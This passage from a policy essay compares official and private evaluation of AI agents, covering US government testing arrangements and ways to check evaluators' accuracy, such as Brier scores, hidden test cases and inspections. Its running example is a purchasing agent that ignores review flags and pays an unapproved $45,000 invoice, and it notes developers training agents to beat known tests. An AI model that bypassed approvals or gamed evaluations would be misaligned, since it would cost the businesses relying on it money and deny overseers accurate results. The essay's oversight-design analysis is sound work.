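But the IIHS example does not support every kind of private rating market. Manufacturers do not choose IIHS as their tester, and the insurers that fund it lose money when cars protect people badly. IIHS is also a single strong private tester working alongside one official tester, rather than one of a dozen competing for manufacturers' business.

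IIHS can also buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's help. Similarly, an evaluator could subscribe to an AI purchasing agent and send it fake invoices, but couldn't see how the agent handles real invoices at other companies unless those companies shared their logs. An official minimum standard for AI agents would therefore have to cover access to evidence as well as safety.

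### The risks of having one judge

The small SUVs show that manufacturers will design for a private test too. With a single official score, though, developers have only one test to design for, and there may be nobody else checking what that test leaves out. If the official test used fake invoices with mismatched bank details, developers could train their agents to catch that trick and neglect others.

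A blind spot in a single official method also affects every product it scores. Suppose 30 of 100 AI purchasing agents share a weakness that the method can't detect. All 30 could get a good score. If three evaluators used different methods, and each had an independent 50% chance of testing for that weakness, at least one would test for it 87.5% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the evaluators copy one another or use the same AI judge, and it disappears if developers can hide the bad results.

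Slow revision would matter more for AI agents than for nursing homes. The regulator added payroll data to the nursing home star ratings eight years after Congress required the data, and added weekend staffing four years after that. A developer may replace the model behind an agent several times in one year. An agency that revised its method just as often would keep up with the products, but buyers would struggle to compare scores from one year to the next.

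A regulator can also be captured. It may depend on the companies it rates for technical knowledge, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Companies that want a lenient rating method need to influence only one organisation, and if they succeed, all their scores rise.

Politicians can also put pressure on the regulator, because a government might want a favoured company to score well or a critic to score badly. Private evaluators have their own conflicts of interest, but no minister appoints all of them.

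### US government tests of AI models

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that would license evaluators under the federal proposals, is the nearest thing the United States has to an official evaluator of advanced AI. On 5 May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026), the agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

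This arrangement has one advantage of official evaluation, since few private evaluators could combine secret intelligence about threats with early access to models, but it lacks most of the others. Developers take part voluntarily, and the tests mainly produce feedback for them rather than a score that a buyer could use. The tests concern national security, so they would not reveal whether a purchasing agent ignores review flags.

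The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its independence is in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre.

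In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result, and closer contact with the White House might help the centre get its findings acted on. But outsiders can't check the results if the centre doesn't publish them. In San Diego, by contrast, anyone could find out from the county's website that the inspectors were lenient.

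### A review framework that nobody can read

The White House has also developed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, following an executive order of 2 June 2026. On 3 August it said the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

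According to people who know about the process, cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, and a mix of officials will review it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

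Of the five decisions behind a score, the public knows a little about who supplies the evidence and almost nothing about the measures, weights, cut-offs or revisions. A company that fails a review under the framework could lose customers or face pressure to delay a release, even though the framework is not a public score.

Critics from across the political spectrum object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work in the open. In September, 28 organisations signed a letter asking the president to release the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The advocacy group Americans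 for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could guide an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass it. The letter accepts that some parts may have to stay confidential. But these reasons apply to the test questions, not to the rules on which models the government reviews, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal.

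The administration has not accepted this distinction so far. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement they had reached that month.

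### When a public body should do the evaluating

Stein and colleagues turn their comparison of industries into three steps for deciding who should evaluate advanced AI:

1. Ask how critical the audit is, given the risks, the secrecy of the information and the cost of checking claims. The more critical it is, the more the auditor's independence matters.
2. If it is less critical, ask who can do it most efficiently, which depends on staff, expertise and access.
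3. Choose the auditor separately for each stage: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

They also found that public bodies tend to do more where a few companies dominate the market. A small agency can examine three developers closely, but it would need private help to examine 3,000.

They would leave some work to supervised private auditors, including tests that need only ordinary use of a model and audits of a developer's security and management. By these criteria, a public body should help test whether an agent can break into other organisations' computers. The agent that paid the $45,000 invoice is a better candidate for private evaluation, because the company that chose it bore the loss, and many such agents run in many different harnesses.

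Even the limited public role would need far more staff than the US has assigned to it. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of employees, as it does for nuclear safety. ABC News describes CAISSI as "tiny". Stein and colleagues suggest funding the work with a mix of public money and industry fees.

The state of the science would also limit what public testers can establish. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. An official seal could make an uncertain result look more certain than the testers believe it is.

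In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic recommends building a public agency that can test models' capabilities and judge their overall risk. It says the agency "could eventually supplement or even substitute for" private evaluators. In the meantime, the framework would require developers to engage at least one private evaluator.

Anthropic is one of the companies the agency would evaluate, so it has an interest in limiting the agency's powers. Still, its proposed safeguards address a real danger of having one public judge. The agency might have to ask a court to impose penalties, and it could act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in court.

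The proposal covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of research that could make these dangers worse. Even if government replaced private evaluators in all four areas, someone else would still have to judge whether a purchasing agent pays the right invoices.

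## How to tell good evaluators from bad ones

Random assignment stops lenient evaluators from attracting extra clients, but it doesn't reward accuracy. Mandel objects to assigning credit rating agencies at random because an agency that gets its share of the work regardless has little reason to do better than an average job. Evaluators of AI agents could also settle for average work unless somebody can find out which of them are right.

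An overseer could judge evaluators by waiting to see which agents cause harm, giving the evaluators logs whose faults it already knows, or inspecting their work. Waiting is the most direct test, but the results often come too late to be useful.

### Comparing ratings with later events

To check credit ratings, analysts take all the securities that held a certain grade on a certain date and count how many defaulted within one, three or ten years. Mandel's check of the 2006 ratings used this method. Recognised US rating agencies must send the SEC performance figures every year.

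Such counts can show whether the grades are in the right order more easily than whether each grade is too high or too low, because a grade doesn't state a probability. According to Mandel, S&P describes a AAA bond as one that could withstand a downturn like the Great Depression. A few calm years can't show whether a bond meets that standard, so Mandel thinks a fair comparison has to cover a whole credit cycle.

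An evaluator of AI agents could make a more testable claim by forecasting the probability that an agent will have a serious incident within a year. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an incident counts as 1 and no incident as 0. Lower scores are better.

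| Agent | Incident? | Evaluator C's forecast | Squared error | Evaluator D's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 25% | 0.5625 |
| Average | | | 0.055 | | 0.1875 |

In this invented example, D correctly expected one agent in four to have an incident but could not tell which one. C could, so it gets a much better score.

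The Brier score also gives evaluators a reason to report what they believe. If an agent's true chance of an incident is p and the evaluator forecasts f, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f equals p. A forecast that is too pessimistic worsens the score as much as one that is too optimistic by the same amount. This matters because Mandel fears that randomly assigned agencies would set their ratings too low to avoid downgrading them later.

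The second term depends on the agent, so an evaluator could improve its score by rating only agents whose results are easy to predict. A fair comparison therefore has to use forecasts for the same agents.

### The difficulty with rare harms

The Brier score barely separates evaluators when incidents are rare. If 1 agent in 200 has a serious incident each year, an evaluator that forecasts the true rate of 0.5% for every agent will score 0.004975 on average, while one that does no work and always forecasts zero will score 0.005.

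Letter grades have the same problem. Suppose that serious incidents hit 1 in 200 agents graded A each year, and 1 in 100 graded B. An overseer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. The standard formula gives the number of agents it needs in each grade:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

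The overseer would have to follow about 4,700 agents per grade for a year, and would expect roughly 23 incidents among the A's and 47 among the B's. With only 500 agents per grade, the A's would have at least as many incidents as the B's about 23% of the time, even if the grades were right.

Real agents would make the comparison harder in several ways:

- **Frequent changes.** If developers replace their models every three months and each new version needs a new rating, the overseer has only three months of evidence per rating. It would then need almost 19,000 agents per grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that parts of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and wants findings to lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold.
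- **Unequal exposure.** Companies may give more work to agents with good grades. If an A agent makes 20,000 payments a year and a B agent makes 5,000, the A agent will have twice as many incidents even if each of its payments is half as risky. Counting incidents per payment helps, but the A agent may also get the larger and more difficult payments.
- **Unreported incidents.** If companies report only half of all incidents, the overseer needs about 9,400 agents per grade. If companies report every incident involving an A agent but only half of those involving a B agent, the two grades will look equally safe.
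- **Warnings that work.** A company that reads a bad rating may add an approval step and prevent the incident, which makes the evaluator look too pessimistic.

Evaluators can gather evidence faster from common mistakes than from rare disasters. If A-rated agents ignore 10% of procurement review flags and B-rated agents ignore 20%, about 200 flagged payments per grade are enough to detect the difference with the same power. But someone still has to show that agents that ignore flags lose more money to fraud.

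### Logs with known faults

In proficiency testing, an organisation sends the same material to several laboratories and compares their answers with a value it established beforehand. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 requires the organisations that run these tests to be competent, impartial and consistent. Kalkar and colleagues want accredited certification bodies to test AI evaluators under this standard.

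Test organisers often express a result as a z-score, which is the laboratory's error divided by the spread they consider acceptable. A score between -2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory. In the earlier example, two evaluators reported violation rates of 4.7% and 2.8% when the true rate was 2%. If the acceptable spread is 0.5 percentage points, the first has a z-score of 5.4 and fails, while the second has 1.6 and passes.

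Testing experts on cases with known answers can show which errors they make and how often. In forensic science, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs that came from different people, but missed 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of examiners missed at least one. Counting only false matches would have made the examiners look almost perfect.

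Those examiners knew they were in a study, and people may take more care when they know someone is testing them. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore slips test samples into its ordinary casework. Callan Hundl and colleagues (2020) report that the center submitted 973 of these samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases among AI evaluators' routine work too. A test organiser could run a purchasing agent in a simulated company, plant faults, and have a cooperating deployer submit the logs as an ordinary job. The organiser would have to plant the faults before the software wrote the log, because editing an old log would break its hash chain and reveal the test. A common logging schema makes such tests much easier, since every evaluator can read the same test file.

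The test needs clean logs as well as faulty ones, or an evaluator could get full marks by flagging everything. With the same power as before, distinguishing an evaluator that catches 90% of faults from one that catches 75% takes only about 100 planted faults for each evaluator. An organiser can get the result in weeks.

Known cases work only for questions with an agreed answer, such as whether anyone approved a payment before the agent made it. They also can't include kinds of fault that nobody has thought of. Evaluators would learn the common tricks, so the organiser would have to replace old cases.

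An evaluator can also apply a poor method perfectly. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of whether the methods work, and cite US nuclear regulators, who check computer models of reactors against experimental data. For purchasing agents, such a study might test whether a high score for obeying review flags goes with lower fraud losses. Kalkar and colleagues add that AI evaluation still lacks institutions to accredit or certify evaluators and established criteria for doing so.

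### What inspectors of auditors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected US auditors since Congress created it after Enron's collapse. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and every three years it inspects smaller firms. Inspectors select most audits for review based on risk and pick some at random. They examine the auditor's working papers on selected topics and question the people who did the work, but don't repeat the whole audit.

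The most serious common finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which generally means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* give the combined rates for the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC:

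| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other auditors did worse. In 2025, BDO and Grant Thornton had rates of 34% and 33%. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

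The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected, but it explains in its report that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the audited company's accounts are materially wrong. An auditor can skip a check on accounts that happen to be correct. The sample is also small. Even if inspectors had picked all 64 audits at random, Deloitte's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, and KPMG's reported rate was 13%.

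Inspectors can also change the rate by changing which audits they pick. Suppose 20% of a firm's risky audits and 2% of its ordinary ones are deficient. If inspectors examine 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones, they will find a rate of about 16%. If they examine 14 risky audits and 50 ordinary ones, the rate falls to about 6%, even though the firm's work is the same. Thomson Reuters' *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* reports a similar caution from an international forum of audit regulators that year-to-year changes don't necessarily reflect lasting changes in quality.

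Nobody has convincingly explained the fall from 20% to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that it was chance at 1 in 14,000, which leaves changes in the audits, the inspection method or the regulator's attitude as possible explanations. The article questions whether better audits explain the whole fall, since the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) treats the lower rates as a sign of real progress, but the center represents audit firms. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that in October PCAOB staff described continued improvement at a broad range of firms.

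The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), changed at about the same time. Ellis (2026), a Canadian journalist who calls the board "defanged", reports that it lost its leadership and part of its budget within a year, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate. In 2025, the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Demetrios Logothetis became chair in February 2026 and plans to overhaul the board's inspections, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*.

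When inspectors issue fewer penalties, outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors have become more lenient. An overseer of AI evaluators could prevent some of this doubt by always inspecting a random sample of files and publishing the sample's results separately from those for risky cases. If it changed its inspection method, it could inspect some files using both the old and new methods.

Kalkar and colleagues propose inspections modeled on the PCAOB's. Inspectors would review a mix of random files, evaluations with serious consequences, and cases that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion was unsupported, the evaluator would pay for new analysis. Serious or repeated failures would stop the evaluator from getting new work and lead to a review of its designation.

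### AEF-1 and California's grounds for suspension

Two existing sets of rules describe what makes an evaluator acceptable. One is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation and has no legal force of its own. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations launched at the research nonprofit Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* event. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator must at least be able to put its own open-ended questions to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. It also needs enough time and computing power, must control its methods and how it presents the results, and must be transparent about those methods. Anyone who owns shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, should take no part.

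According to the text of California's SB 813 that GovBuddy reproduces, the state agency must consider several grounds when it writes its procedures for suspending or ending an evaluator's designation. These include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, inadequate documentation, and conduct that casts doubt on the evaluator's integrity, objectivity or competence.

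The company under assessment may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

AEF-1 could disqualify an evaluation because the developer allowed only two days for it, even if the evaluator did nothing wrong. SB 813 could remove an evaluator for misrepresenting what it did, even if it had all the time it needed. The two would complement each other, and the law already requires California's agency to consider standards from outside experts.

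Neither set of rules directly measures accuracy. An evaluator could have full access, careful records and no conflicts of interest, and still misread the logs. California could address this by treating repeated failure in proficiency tests as evidence of incompetence, which is already one of its grounds.

Another gap, according to Adan and colleagues, is that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator has enough access for someone to assess its work. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Evaluators that designed tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access had partial independence at most. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks about fraud and phishing, but no public record shows that it ran the models. An evaluator in that position may do excellent work but be unable to repeat it without another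 organisation's permission.

### A second reading of the same file

A common evidence standard makes repeat evaluations much easier because evaluators can read a stored log without access to the model. An overseer can give the log to a second evaluator, which reaches its own verdict before learning the first evaluator's. A PCAOB inspector, by contrast, starts from the first auditor's working papers and mainly checks whether they support that auditor's conclusion.

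Second readings can catch a lot of mistakes. In the fingerprint study, a second examiner working independently would have detected all the false matches and most of the missed ones. A second reading would help less if both evaluators used the same AI judge, and it can't recover events that the deployer left out of the log.

As with accuracy bonuses, only errors of fact should count against an evaluator. For example, it is a factual error to report that procurement approved the $45,000 order when the log shows "pending". An evaluator that notices the missing approval but doesn't blame the agent hasn't made a factual error.

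A second reading is fair only if the first evaluator has kept its instructions and the version of its AI judge along with the log. The file also has to be kept long enough. US auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, while the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. A deployer that kept only the minimum might already have deleted the evidence if the company discovered after a year that its consultancy had never done the work. Longer storage would also let an overseer reread old logs with better AI judges and find out which evaluators had missed faults that were visible at the time.

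### Should government rate the evaluators?

Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers. An agency could judge an evaluator's reasoning within weeks, without waiting for an incident. But an evaluator can argue well for a wrong conclusion, so the agency would be rewarding good writing unless it also checked the facts.

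This would partly bring back the single official score, this time for evaluators instead of agents. Evaluators would all aim for the same rating, and the agency could influence their methods much as a fund administrator could. Several evaluators could then reach the same verdict because the same officials had selected them. A pooled fund would give the rating even more influence, since a poorly rated evaluator could lose nearly all its income.

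A mistaken official rating of evaluators would still do less damage than a mistaken official score for agents. The agency would examine perhaps a dozen evaluators instead of thousands of agents, so it could study each one closely. Evaluators could still disagree about whether an agent was safe enough, and a buyer could hire an evaluator that the agency rated poorly, unless the law forbade it.

Mandel's objections to a government gatekeeper for credit ratings apply here too. If the gatekeeper relies on measured results, agencies will game the measure. If it only requires enough qualified staff and a published method, it will admit mediocre agencies. Mandel also expects the government to pressure agencies that rate its debt. An AI evaluator might hesitate to fail an agent that a government department had bought.

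The agency could publish separate results for each evaluator instead of a single grade: the share of planted faults it caught, its false alarm rate, and how often a second reading found a factual error. It could set a minimum standard on each measure and let buyers decide which matters most.

Different bodies could also produce these results. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the oversight body that inspects the files would not evaluate AI systems itself, so it would have no verdicts of its own to defend when judging an evaluator.
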